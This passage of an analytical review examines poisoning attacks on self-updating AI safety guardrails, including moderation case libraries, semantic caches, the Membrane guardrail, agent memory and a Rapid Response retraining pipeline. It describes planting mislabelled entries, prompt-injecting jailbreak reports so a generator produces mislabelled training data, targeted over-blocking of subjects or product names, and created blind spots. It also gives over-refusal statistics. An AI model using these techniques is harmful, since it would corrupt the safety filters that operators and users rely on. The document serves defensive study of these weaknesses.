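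Two defences from 2026, both for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, examine the retrieved items instead. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document shifts the internal state of a separate model and removes the documents that differ most from the majority. Its proof requires that poisoned documents make up less than half of those retrieved, that genuine ones cluster together and that poisoned ones lie clearly apart. Genuine moderation cases often disagree near a policy boundary, so this filter could remove correct cases that are in the minority.

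*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't rely on such separation for its majority condition. It forms many small combinations of the retrieved texts and looks for a tight group containing more than half of the combinations. Most combinations must therefore be free of poisoned texts. With pairs drawn from 16 items, this holds for up to four poisoned items, since the other 12 still form 66 of the 120 possible pairs. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly. The proof limits how far poisoned texts can shift the combined embedding, but it doesn't guarantee the final answer.

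All of these guarantees fail once planted items form a majority of the relevant neighbourhood, and in CaseLaw that takes nine cases.

### Getting nine cases into the library

CaseLaw's library grows from its own moderation logs. The system stores the posts it handles, with their labels, in a temporary repository. Moderators check a sample from time to time, and a batch becomes eligible for the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels.

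This rule controls the average quality of a batch but gives almost no protection against a small, concentrated attack. If moderators check every case in a batch of 1,000 and only nine are bad, agreement is 99.1%. A batch with 50 bad cases would also pass a full check, and 50 are enough to overturn unanimous votes on five separate subjects.

Sampling makes detection even less likely. Lu and colleagues don't give the sample size for these batches, but they had 10% of the labels in the original library rechecked. A random 10% of the 1,000 cases would include none of the nine bad ones about 39% of the time. The batch would fail only if the sample included at least six of them, and the chance of that is less than one in 10,000.

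A larger sample would help only if moderators treated each wrong label as a possible attack. They would have to check about 28% of the batch, or 280 labels, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine. One disagreement among 280 labels would look like ordinary human error, especially since the field's standard for moderators' own labels is 95% agreement.

A better check would group similar cases and test each group separately. Nine mislabelled cases about one subject would then make up all or most of a group, and that group's agreement rate would be close to zero. Moderators could also record the margin of every vote and review narrow results. An attacker who plants only nine cases against a unanimous neighbourhood wins 9–7, and would need several more to win by a margin wide enough to look secure.

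An outside user controls the wording of these cases but not their labels. The easiest way to plant mislabeled cases would be to post many variants of something CaseLaw already misjudges, so that the errors enter the library from the logs. Even without an attacker, a popular phrase that the system mislabels could enter dozens of times through ordinary use, and each copy would make the next error more likely.

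Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases can "amplify correlated annotation errors" and overwhelm a vote without covering anything new. When they raised the share of near-duplicates from zero to 75% in a library kept at 40,000 cases, the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. F1 fell similarly, to 69.3%, when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and the lowest recall for any label dropped from 76.6% to 51.4%. Nobody planted false labels in these experiments, so they measured the effects of skew rather than poisoning.

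Removing near-duplicates would stop the crudest attacks, in which someone submits the same text nine times, but not necessarily an attack that uses nine differently worded cases. Two cases can each have a similarity of 0.90 to a post but only 0.62 to each other, because they can differ from the post in opposite directions. A filter strict enough to remove such pairs would also remove many useful precedents. Giving less weight to cases from unproven contributors could also help, but it wouldn't protect against a trusted moderator who plants cases.

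An insider has a particularly good opportunity during a policy change, when moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. If the exemptions affected the same share of the library as of the whole dataset, moderators changed about 8,000 labels, and nine false changes among them would be easy to miss. However, CaseLaw keeps versions of label revisions and lists of affected cases, so once somebody notices the problem, the operator can restore the old labels without retraining.

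### Attacks on shared semantic caches

Nobody has published an attack on CaseLaw, but there is good evidence that outsiders can abuse similarity matching in a semantic cache, a shared store of earlier chatbot questions and their answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the user gets the old answer, which saves the cost of running the language model.

In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues planted cache entries that answered other people's questions with text they had chosen. They succeeded in 82% of attempts on AWS, 89% on Microsoft's Azure and 87% on Alibaba's cloud. They had only an ordinary user's access and didn't know which embedding models the services used. They ran the experiments on their own deployments, so no other customers received false answers. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026)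 reports the same basic weakness, in which questions with different meanings match the same cache entry.

These success rates don't carry over to CaseLaw. One bad entry is enough to poison a cache, because a cache stores new entries automatically and returns only the best match. CaseLaw normally requires several bad cases, though one is enough when no genuine case qualifies, and moderators check samples before admission. An attacker would also have to predict how NoteCap summarises a post, and the summary may omit whatever made the wording effective. But planted cases would probably last longer. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, while a case stays in CaseLaw's library until someone removes or corrects it.

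In the cache study, filters that examined each stored question by itself missed many of the attacks because the questions often looked harmless. Wu and colleagues did better, with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.92, by checking whether the stored answer fitted the new user's question. Their check works less well on matters of opinion, where a manipulated answer can still sound natural, and many moderation decisions are matters of opinion. CaseLaw could similarly use a language model to check whether the winning label fits the post. That would bring back the cost and inconsistency its designers wanted to avoid, although an operator could limit the check to a sample of posts or to close votes.

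Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to caches accepting approximate matches and sharing entries between users. These features make a cache useful, and CaseLaw depends on both. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when the paper appeared.

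## Poisoning tests on Membrane, a guardrail that learns from its traffic

Membrane, which researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank presented in June 2026, writes its own entries from the messages it handles, and a new entry can influence the next decision. CaseLaw, by contrast, holds new cases in a temporary repository until moderators have checked a sample of them. In poisoning tests, Choi and colleagues got Membrane to refuse almost a third of harmless prompts, but they could hardly increase the share of harmful prompts it let through.

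### From a pair of messages to an entry

Membrane learns from pairs of messages, one harmful and the other similar but harmless. In one example, the harmful message uses role-play to obtain a long passage of *A Game of Thrones*, and the harmless one asks for an analysis of a scene from the same novel. The resulting entry lists conditions for blocking (an assumed persona and a request for text that imitates a protected work) and conditions for allowing (analysis or criticism that doesn't reproduce the text). Membrane files the entry under the tactic, here "role injection", instead of the subject, so one entry can catch the same trick on many subjects. A wrong entry could in principle cause errors on just as many.

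One language model, Qwen3-8B, fills each role in a separate step. As the "Planner", it looks at how the guardrail handled the pair and decides whether to create, update or delete an entry or to change nothing. As the "Writer", it drafts the text. Ordinary program code then rejects any draft that lacks a required field, nearly duplicates an existing entry or would take the bank past 200 entries. These rules check only an entry's form, so an entry that treats a harmless message as harmful can pass.

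When a new message arrives, Membrane retrieves 15 candidate entries by embedding similarity. The model, now acting as the "Retrieval Critic", marks each one as applying, possibly applying or not applying, and Membrane drops those that don't apply. The same model then acts as the guard, reading the message, a list of forbidden categories and up to five entries before it decides. If no entry clearly applies, Membrane passes on the five nearest anyway, with the critic's marks attached. Harmless messages are the most likely to match nothing in a bank of attack patterns, so this fallback may make the critic less effective on the messages where false refusals arise.

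### Why banks of attacks over-block

An embedding mostly reflects subject and wording, and attackers and ordinary users often share both. A pharmacist's question about which medicines are dangerous in combination sounds much like a poisoner's. If the bank holds only attacks, no entry supports answering the pharmacist. Each new attack entry also brings more ordinary questions close enough to match an attack.

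Choi and colleagues measured the effect by adding Membrane's parts one at a time and testing each version on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each request with the help of a language model. The figures are averages over the plain requests and six jailbreak methods that disguise them.

| Version | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless prompts refused |
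|---|---|---|
| Guard without a bank | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Bank of past messages and verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Written entries with blocking conditions only | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Adding a field for allowing conditions | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Adding harmless counterparts to fill that field | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| Adding the Retrieval Critic | 11.2% | 3.9% |

Membrane started over-blocking when it began to turn attacks into general rules. A field for exceptions made little difference while the Writer had no harmless message to draw them from. On AgentHarm, a similar benchmark for AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, false refusals fell from 29.3% to 13.2% once the pairs supplied those exceptions.

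Attack-only banks don't always over-block this much. RAD, an earlier guardrail whose bank Choi and colleagues describe as one-sided, refused 2.8% to 4.4% of harmless HarmBench prompts. However, it missed more harmful prompts than Membrane under all six jailbreak methods.

Storing harmless examples alongside attacks isn't enough if the labelling is biased. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a guardrail that stores both as records of a language model's internal activity. It averages the nearest attack records and the nearest harmless ones separately, then labels a new prompt by whichever average is closer. The system then simulates a response, and a reviewing model checks it before MAAG stores the result. The reviewer is instructed to favour refusal when it is unsure whether a prompt is a jailbreak, so most doubtful prompts may be stored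 as attacks.

Membrane's false refusals also rose without deliberate poisoning. When Choi and colleagues let it learn from live streams of an unfamiliar type of jailbreak, the false refusal rate rose in 11 of 12 streams, in the worst case from 5.1% to 17.0%. Learning from these streams also greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. On HarmBench, a guard made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B instead refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the harmless prompts, while Membrane with its live bank refused only 3.6% to 5.4%.

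### The poisoning tests

Choi and colleagues first started Membrane with 80 unpoisoned pairs of messages, then simulated two attackers. The first controls the feedback on the guardrail's performance but can't see inside the system, so every false lesson has to pass through the Planner, the Writer and the validation rules. The second knows the entry format and writes finished entries directly into the bank.

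Each attacker tried to make harmless prompts look harmful and, in separate runs, harmful prompts look harmless. The poisoning rate was 10% or 20%. The bank holds at most 200 entries, so a 20% rate means at most 40 poisoned ones.

| Attacker's access | Direction | Measure | Clean | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | Over-blocking | Harmless prompts refused | 10.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
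| Writes to the bank | Over-blocking | Harmless prompts refused | 10.8% | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Writes to the bank, entries at one-tenth weight | Over-blocking | Harmless prompts refused | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Feedback only | Blind spot | Harmful prompts let through | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Writes to the bank | Blind spot | Harmful prompts let through | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Writes to the bank, entries at one-tenth weight | Blind spot | Harmful prompts let through | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

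The attempts to create a blind spot mostly caused more over-blocking. Each direction had its own clean baseline, and in the blind-spot runs the guardrail refused 5.0% of harmless prompts with a clean bank. With 20% of the bank poisoned, it refused 9.2% after the feedback attack and 7.5% after the direct one.

The published rates all fit a sample of 240 prompts. If that was the size, the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is one extra prompt, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The rise from 10.8% to 32.1% would be 51 extra refusals, far too many to be chance. The refused requests were also ordinary ones. Three of the researchers rated how harmful the requests looked in a sample of 100 of the harmless counterparts, and the average was 1.23 out of 5.

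Choi and colleagues report that the feedback attacker's bad entries appeared in at most 7.5% of the sets retrieved for the guard, and the direct attacker's in at most 9.2%. If the 9.2% counts sets, it seems too small to explain a 21-point rise in refusals. It would make more sense as a share of the places in those sets. Each set has five places, so bad entries filling 9.2% of all places could affect up to 46% of prompts.

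The Retrieval Critic removed only 33% to 44% of the bad entries that were retrieved, partly because its instructions are to keep an entry when the evidence is unclear and leave the decision to the guard. This policy preserves useful warnings about new attacks, but it also lets through false entries written with some care.

### Why false permissions had little effect

CaseLaw counts each retrieved case as a vote, and enough votes decide the outcome. Membrane's guard receives its entries as guidance, which Choi and colleagues call "non-authoritative context", along with the forbidden categories, and then makes its own decision. A false entry that permits a harmful request therefore has to make the model overlook a written prohibition. It may also have to compete with genuine entries that support blocking.

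But the entries are advisory in both directions, so their advisory role alone can't explain why over-blocking was so much easier to cause. The forbidden categories probably account for some of the difference. They give the guard a separate reason to block a harmful request, while it has no comparable statement that a harmless request is allowed. Class-RAG showed the same asymmetry when its labels were reversed.

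The poisoning tests probably used relatively easy prompts, so they may have made blind spots look rarer than they would be in practice. Without poisoning, the guardrail missed 2.1% of harmful prompts in these tests, but an average of 9.1% across the seven HarmBench settings in another of the researchers' experiments. A false permission might matter more for a harmful request that is already hard to detect, such as one presented as academic research. The unpoisoned guardrail missed 22.3% of harmful prompts under the persuasion-based jailbreak method.

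Entries for AI agents can go beyond advice by including a "safe veto", a condition under which an apparently harmful action is acceptable. The guard is instructed to allow a message that clearly matches this condition, even if other features look unsafe. A false veto would therefore come much closer to deciding the guard's verdict. Choi and colleagues ran the poisoning tests only on HarmBench, whose entries don't use the veto, so they didn't test the effect of a false one.

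The tests also left out attackers who know the guard's instructions and write false permissions to exploit them. Such an attacker could adjust the wording until the guard accepted it, while the attackers in the tests used fixed strategies. Membrane's developers designed the attacks themselves and used a single English-language benchmark. The small increase in missed attacks is encouraging for that setting, but an operator couldn't treat it as an upper limit.

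### What one-tenth weight does

The repair that worked in the tests was to give entries from an unvetted source a weight of 0.1 and leave the others at 1. Membrane ranks entries by similarity multiplied by weight. It first converts the cosine to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = weight × (1 + cosine)/2.

An unvetted entry that matches a message perfectly has a cosine of 1 and scores 0.1. A vetted entry unrelated to the message has a cosine of 0 and scores 0.5. A vetted entry scores below 0.1 only if its cosine is under −0.8, which is very unusual for two pieces of text. An unvetted entry therefore almost never appears in the candidate list as long as the bank has enough vetted entries to fill it. None appeared in the tests, and the small remaining differences from the clean rates are probably noise.

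This weight effectively quarantines an entry until somebody vets it. It would suppress a correct warning about a new jailbreak as thoroughly as a false one, which would take away much of the speed that makes a self-updating bank attractive. A milder weight would let some unvetted entries outrank vetted ones. At 0.8, an unvetted entry with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.76, just above the 0.75 for a vetted entry with a cosine of 0.5. Choi and colleagues report results only for weights of 1 and 0.1.

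The repair also depends on knowing which entries are unvetted. In the tests, those were the entries written directly to the bank. Entries from the normal learning process receive full weight, including those an attacker produces with false feedback, so there is no evidence that the repair would stop this attack. If an operator instead gave all automatically written entries a weight of 0.1, Membrane would stop learning from its traffic until a person approved each lesson.

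Updates to existing entries can also bypass the weighting. When Membrane refuses a harmless message, the Planner can broaden the allowing conditions of the entry responsible, and the revised entry keeps its old weight. Someone who falsely reported correct refusals as mistakes might gradually broaden what a trusted entry allows without adding a new one. An operator could limit the damage by storing each revision separately, with its own source and weight, and restoring the earlier text if the revision proved wrong. The entries are in readable language, so a reviewer can at least see what changed.

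### What studies of agent memory add

More researchers have studied poisoning in the memories of AI agents, which keep notes on users, past tasks and documents between sessions, than in guardrail banks. A false note might lead an agent to recommend the wrong supplier or send data to a stranger, while a false guardrail entry changes what the filter blocks, so success rates for one can't be used as estimates for the other. But both systems can turn untrusted text into a lasting entry, and some defences could work in either.

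Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents typically store whatever the model decides to remember without checking it first. On average, 50.46% of their attacks on two agent systems succeeded, even though the attacker controlled only outside material, such as web pages and emails, and couldn't edit the memory directly. Membrane checks notes before storing them, but only for structure and duplication, and most of the attacks Dash and colleagues describe would produce a well-formed note.

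A stricter arrangement is to quarantine new entries before promoting them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from agent to agent, proposes keeping untrusted candidate notes apart from trusted memory and giving the software that runs the agent, not the language model, control over which notes move across. Trusted memory then accepts only structured entries with little authority, which makes it safer but less expressive than free text. In a guardrail, a candidate entry could run silently beside the live bank while the operator records which messages it would have blocked. A false entry about pharmacists' questions would show up in that record before any pharmacist was refused.

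Promoting an entry requires some way to measure trust, and a well-written entry is easy to mistake for a reliable one. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a confident-sounding injection can receive a high trust score from a system that judges notes by their content. To prevent this, the paper scores content and source separately and uses the lower score, so good writing can't make up for an unknown author. The source's limit on trust still applies when a trusted program passes on untrusted material.

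Merging entries raises a similar difficulty. In the experiments in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), notes that an agent writes after reading an outside document count as untrusted and expire after 20 sessions. A merged note takes the lowest trust and the earliest expiry date of its parts. Membrane does the opposite when it updates an entry, giving the new text the old entry's full weight. But if a guardrail copied the stricter rule, an attacker could get a sound blocking entry demoted, or eventually deleted, by causing an untrusted update to it. Keeping revisions separate would avoid both problems.

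#### Storing a claim without acting on it

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent store untrusted claims but restricts their use. The system labels each claim with the effect it would have if the agent accepted it, how much authority its source has, and whom that authority covers. A web page can support only a description of the page's content. The agent may repeat that description when a user asks about the page, but can't treat it as the user's preference or permission.

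When Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem with GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in their study, 6.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 49.8% without the defence. The planted claim still entered memory in 57.6% of attacks, but the agent retrieved it for the attacker's target question in only 2.8%. A rival defence that withheld everything derived from outside material reduced the success rate to 2.4%, but the agent could then recall only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 85.9% under SAFE-Mem.

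Li and colleagues also ran the kind of test that is missing for Membrane, rewriting every attack to target a particular part of their own design. The attacks' success rate on GPT-4o-mini and two other models rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. This protection relies on accurate records of where each sentence came from, which they assume an attacker can't forge. It wouldn't stop a genuine user of a guardrail from giving dishonest feedback, because the record would correctly name that user as the source.

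A guardrail shared by several companies could apply one customer's unreviewed feedback only to that customer's own traffic. False reports would then mainly harm the company that sent them, and reviewers could decide later whether to apply the feedback more widely. A guardrail has fewer harmless uses for an untrusted entry than an agent does. It could show the entry to a moderator or use it to flag a message for review, but letting the entry influence an automatic block would bring back the original risk.

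#### Checking twice

In *HEAMS*, a framework from the Mila institute in Quebec for evaluating agent memory, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) measured how well two checks work together. They took 360 attacks from Dash and colleagues' benchmark and planted the false memories themselves. A language model screened memories before storage, on retrieval or at both points.

| Checks in use | Answers still influenced by the planted memory |
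|---|---|
| None | 60.00% |
| Before storage | 15.00% |
| On retrieval | 17.78% |
| Both | 11.39% |

The two checks worked better together than either did alone, but they evidently missed many of the same attacks. The storage check left a quarter of the successful attacks in place, and the retrieval check left about three-tenths. If their mistakes were unrelated, using both would have left about 4.4% of answers influenced, not 11.39%. The storage check stopped 68.33% of the type of attack it handled worst, and the worst result with both checks was no better. Goel and colleagues used language models to score the answers and hadn't compared those scores with human judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

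Membrane may have the same weakness, because Qwen3-8B writes the entries, decides which are relevant and makes the final decision. If the model accepts a false entry in one role, it may also accept it in the others. Using a different model as the critic could make shared mistakes less likely, though Choi and colleagues don't compare the two arrangements in their poisoning tests.

A more aggressive critic would have its own drawbacks. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested agent-memory defences on conversations that contained no attacks. A filter that judged memories on retrieval dropped 2.2% of them, but this affected 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 sampled removals found no good reason for 48 of them. Answer accuracy didn't measurably fall, but in a guardrail the dropped entry might be the only one that lets it recognise a new jailbreak or permit a pharmacist's question.

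## Poisoned attack reports in the Rapid Response pipeline

If an operator deletes a false entry from Membrane's bank, the guardrail stops using it, but a guardrail trained from a bank keeps what it learned until it is retrained. Rapid Response, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed in 2024, trains a guardrail on examples that a language model mass-produces from recently observed attacks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who can only report attacks can make such a guardrail block nearly every harmless question on a chosen subject by poisoning about 1% of its training set.

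### From one attack to a thousand variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no guardrail will stop every jailbreak in advance, so it proposes watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole family soon after the first example appears. It also assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance by having a slower model or a person examine the chatbot's answers. A generator model reads the observed attack, summarises its strategy and writes similar attacks with other harmful aims, a step the paper calls proliferation. The operator then fine-tunes the guardrail on these variants mixed with ordinary harmless messages.

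In the main test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 variants for each of six jailbreak strategies. The guardrail was Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier. With one observed example of each strategy, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Much of the benefit came from the variants. About 12% of attacks still succeeded when the guardrail trained only on the observed attacks, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

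Peng and colleagues also tried a version that works more like Class-RAG, giving the guardrail the five most similar attacks as examples for each decision. It stopped fewer attacks than fine-tuning did. They warned that attackers who knew how an operator's rapid response worked might design attacks to exploit it, and called for more research on this.

### What Anthropic has said about using it

Anthropic adopted the method for AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng and colleagues and describes the same steps, in which a language model generates many attacks similar to the observed ones and the company trains a classifier on them. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on the threat.

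Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier guardrail. It split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and tested the retrained classifier on the later half. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could add days.

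The same test produced some over-blocking, so the classifier became skewed even without an attacker. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would help.

Anthropic still listed rapid response among its protections in a February 2026 risk report. That June, it retrained a classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement doesn't mention generated variants, so it is unclear whether Anthropic used the 2024 method or trained the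 classifier another way. Two months later, the company reduced over-blocking in biology by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The number of people who can report attacks has grown since 2025. Anthropic's original bug bounty, which pays for reports of jailbreaks, required an invitation. The company has since opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives an email address where any user can report a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also mentions that the company was using a jailbreak from those two government bodies to improve its safeguards.

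Other examples come from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built an automated system for attacking its own classifiers and had compared it with bug bounties across three generations of classifiers. An operator that generates its own attacks depends less on strangers' reports. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes having Claude assess the safety of its own conversations, which helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The conversations Claude flags still contain text written by users.

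Anthropic sorts reports by severity before acting on them. For cybersecurity, it has drafted a scale that considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. These criteria are sensible for deciding which report to address first, but they measure the jailbreak's danger to the chatbot. A report with any score could still contain text that misleads a generator.

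### Eighteen reports

Huang and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with newer models. They used Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, as the guardrail and versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 as generators. They had 900 attack reports, 300 from each of three jailbreak methods. The generator turned each report into about three training examples, for a total of 3,000, and they added 3,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

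The attacker in the study can change only the wording of some of the reports, not the harmless messages or any label. Before the pipeline accepts a changed report, a judge model checks that it still works as an attack.

The attacker adds a prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in material that a model is only supposed to process. These instructions make the generator write ordinary harmless questions instead of new attacks. Because the pipeline labels everything the generator writes as an attack, those questions enter the training set marked "unsafe".

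Checking reports would normally stop the people who submit them from controlling the labels. Here the check works correctly, because the report is a jailbreak and should be labeled "unsafe". The error arises only when the pipeline applies the same label to the generator's output, which nobody has checked.

The study's main poisoning rate is 1%, because 18 reports, at an average of three and a third examples each, produce 60 of the 6,000 examples. This is an upper bound, since the generator sometimes ignored the injected instructions.

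Those 18 reports were also 2% of the 900, and the 60 examples were 2% of the 3,000 supposed attacks. In this experiment, the generator increased the number of poisoned items without increasing the attacker's share of the attack data. More importantly, it turned correctly labelled reports into wrongly labelled examples.

In the original design of Peng and colleagues, the share can also grow. Each strategy gets 1,000 variants regardless of how many reports the operator has seen, so if a strategy is known from a single report, all 1,000 derive from that report. With six strategies, that one report would supply a sixth of the generated attacks. Huang and colleagues warn that a single input can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, which fits this design better than their own ratio of about three to one. An operator could limit the effect by capping the share of the training set that derives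 from any one contributor, or by waiting for a second, independent report before generating the full number, though waiting would slow the response.

The experiments did not use Anthropic's production classifiers, so the results show a weakness in the method rather than a successful attack on Claude. David Huang, one of the lead researchers, is affiliated with both Anthropic and Princeton University. Before publication, the team informed the organisations it thought the findings might affect and received approval to publish.

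### What the retrained guardrail blocked

In the first set of attacks, Huang and colleagues chose a format for the guardrail to reject, such as JSON, HTML or YAML, which are standard ways of laying out text or data for computers. They tested the attack on harmless questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then on questions from GPQA, which they had not used in the poisoning. Unpoisoned guardrails blocked almost none of these questions in any format.

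| Format the attacker chose | MMLU questions blocked in that format | GPQA questions blocked in that format | Highest share of MMLU questions blocked in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

The damage was mostly confined to the chosen format, though multiple choice was the main exception. A developer whose program sends questions as JSON could lose the service entirely while people using a chat window noticed nothing.

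A second set of attacks tried to make the guardrail block harmless questions about a chosen subject. The guardrail blocked 98% of them when the target was professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. In subjects the attacker hadn't chosen, it blocked an average of 4.7% of questions. The attack on econometrics affected other subjects more than most of the attacks did, including machine learning, probably because the two fields share many concepts.

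The attack also worked on product names. When the target was "ChatGPT", the guardrail blocked 95% of harmless queries containing the name in one test and 98% in another. It blocked fewer than 12% of queries about comparable products in the first test and 19% of queries about Claude in the second. Attacks on the names Claude and Gemini gave similar results. A cruder version of the ChatGPT attack made the guardrail block 48% of the queries about Claude, so it would have been much easier to notice. A company could use this kind of attack to keep a rival's product out of an AI model's answers.

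These effects are far larger than those of false feedback on Membrane, but Huang and colleagues measured the damage on questions the attacker had chosen, while most of Membrane's test prompts had no particular connection with the poisoned entries.

Results for broader attacks were less consistent. The introduction to *Rapid Poison* reports false positive rates of up to 88% on general harmless queries with 1% of the training data poisoned. However, a chart of four test sets shows rates of 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. The results for narrow targets are more reliable, and narrow attacks are probably also more useful to an attacker who wants the damage to last.

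Huang and colleagues also used the same reporting route to create blind spots in the guardrail. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it missed up to 96% of the harmful requests in one test.

### Learned shortcuts

During training, a classifier learns to rely on whichever feature best predicts the label, whether or not that feature is related to harm. Relying on an unrelated feature is called shortcut learning.

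Suppose all 60 poisoned examples are multiple-choice questions, and only 10 of the 3,000 harmless messages have that format. The overall poisoning rate is 1%, but 60 of the 70 multiple-choice questions in the training set, or 86%, are labeled "unsafe". The guardrail can then match most of these labels by reacting to the format alone. If the operator had included 600 harmless multiple-choice questions, only 9% of the questions in that format would be poisoned, and the format would be a poor guide to the label. These counts are invented, but they show why such a small poisoning rate can have such a large effect, and CaseLaw's vote has the same weakness.

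The GPQA results are good evidence that the guardrail had learned to use question format as a shortcut. The poisoned examples came from MMLU, but the guardrail also blocked GPQA questions on different material when they had the same format. If it had only memorised the poisoned questions or their subjects, most of the GPQA questions should have passed.

Adding more harmless examples, which Anthropic suggested for its biology problem, might therefore also weaken this attack. It would work best for formats and major subjects, which an operator can list in advance, but nobody can list every company, person or organisation that an attacker might choose. An operator could instead check each new training set for words and formats that appear almost only under the "unsafe" label. A person would have to review these, because some would be genuine signs of a new jailbreak. Huang and colleagues tested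 neither measure.

### Why narrow damage is hard to notice

Retrained guardrails are usually tested on whether they catch the attacks they were trained to catch, and a poisoned guardrail can pass this test. Huang and colleagues trained their guardrail until it caught at least 90% of a separate set of attacks from each jailbreak method. An operator who checked only this detection rate would conclude that the update had worked.

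A test on general harmless traffic might also miss this attack, as it might miss the guardrail that blocks mentions of one trade union. If professional law made up 1% of harmless messages, the attack would add about one percentage point to the false positive rate. In Anthropic's own test, retraining without an attacker added 3.6 points on biology questions. Operators expect some extra over-blocking after an urgent update. The June 2026 classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic announced this as a known drawback. There is no sign that poisoning contributed, but an operator used to such increases may take longer to suspect an attack.

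The affected users are better placed to notice, provided they learn what happened. When the classifier blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This fallback limits the harm, but it may also reduce complaints, and complaints from lawyers about legal questions would be one of the clearest signs of an attack on that subject.

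A broad attack is easier to detect, but it can let real attacks through as well as cause over-blocking. Peng and colleagues adjusted the blocking threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate where it had been. If poisoning raises the scores of harmless messages in general, an operator who does the same has to raise the threshold, and more real attacks then get through. Huang and colleagues list this among the attacker's possible motives.

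Breaking down the results of the pre-release test by subject and format would catch many narrow attacks. With 100 harmless questions for each subject or format, a rise from almost none blocked to 98, or even to 47, would be unmistakable. Anthropic could probably fit this into its one to two hours of evaluation, since it only requires running the classifier on a few thousand more questions. Names are harder to cover, for the reason already given.

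Once someone has found the problem, the pipeline's speed helps the operator recover. If the operator has recorded which report each variant came from, it can remove the bad report and all its variants and build a clean classifier in less than an hour, based on Anthropic's figures. Without that record, someone would have to find 60 bad examples among thousands of generated texts.

### Screening the reports and hardening the generator

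Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a screening model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which checked each report for injected instructions before the generator read it. It missed 10.3% of poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Its miss rate varied with the attack and was 24.1% in the hardest group.

At the average rate, about two of 18 poisoned reports would get through, enough for about six training examples. To get 18 through, an attacker would have to submit about 175, and the screen would catch 157 of them. The 900 clean reports in a pipeline of this size would trigger only about 34 false alarms, so the extra detections should alert an operator if someone counts them instead of just discarding the reports. For the hardest group, the attacker would need only about 75 submissions, and the screen would catch 57.

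Discarding a flagged report is safer than trying to remove the injected text from it. In tests on reports that the screen had correctly flagged, attempts at removal deleted the entire report in 35% of cases and left traces of the injection in 56%. But a discarded report may describe a working jailbreak that the operator has never seen. A person could write a new example of the technique, which would take time but keep the attacker's wording away from the generator.

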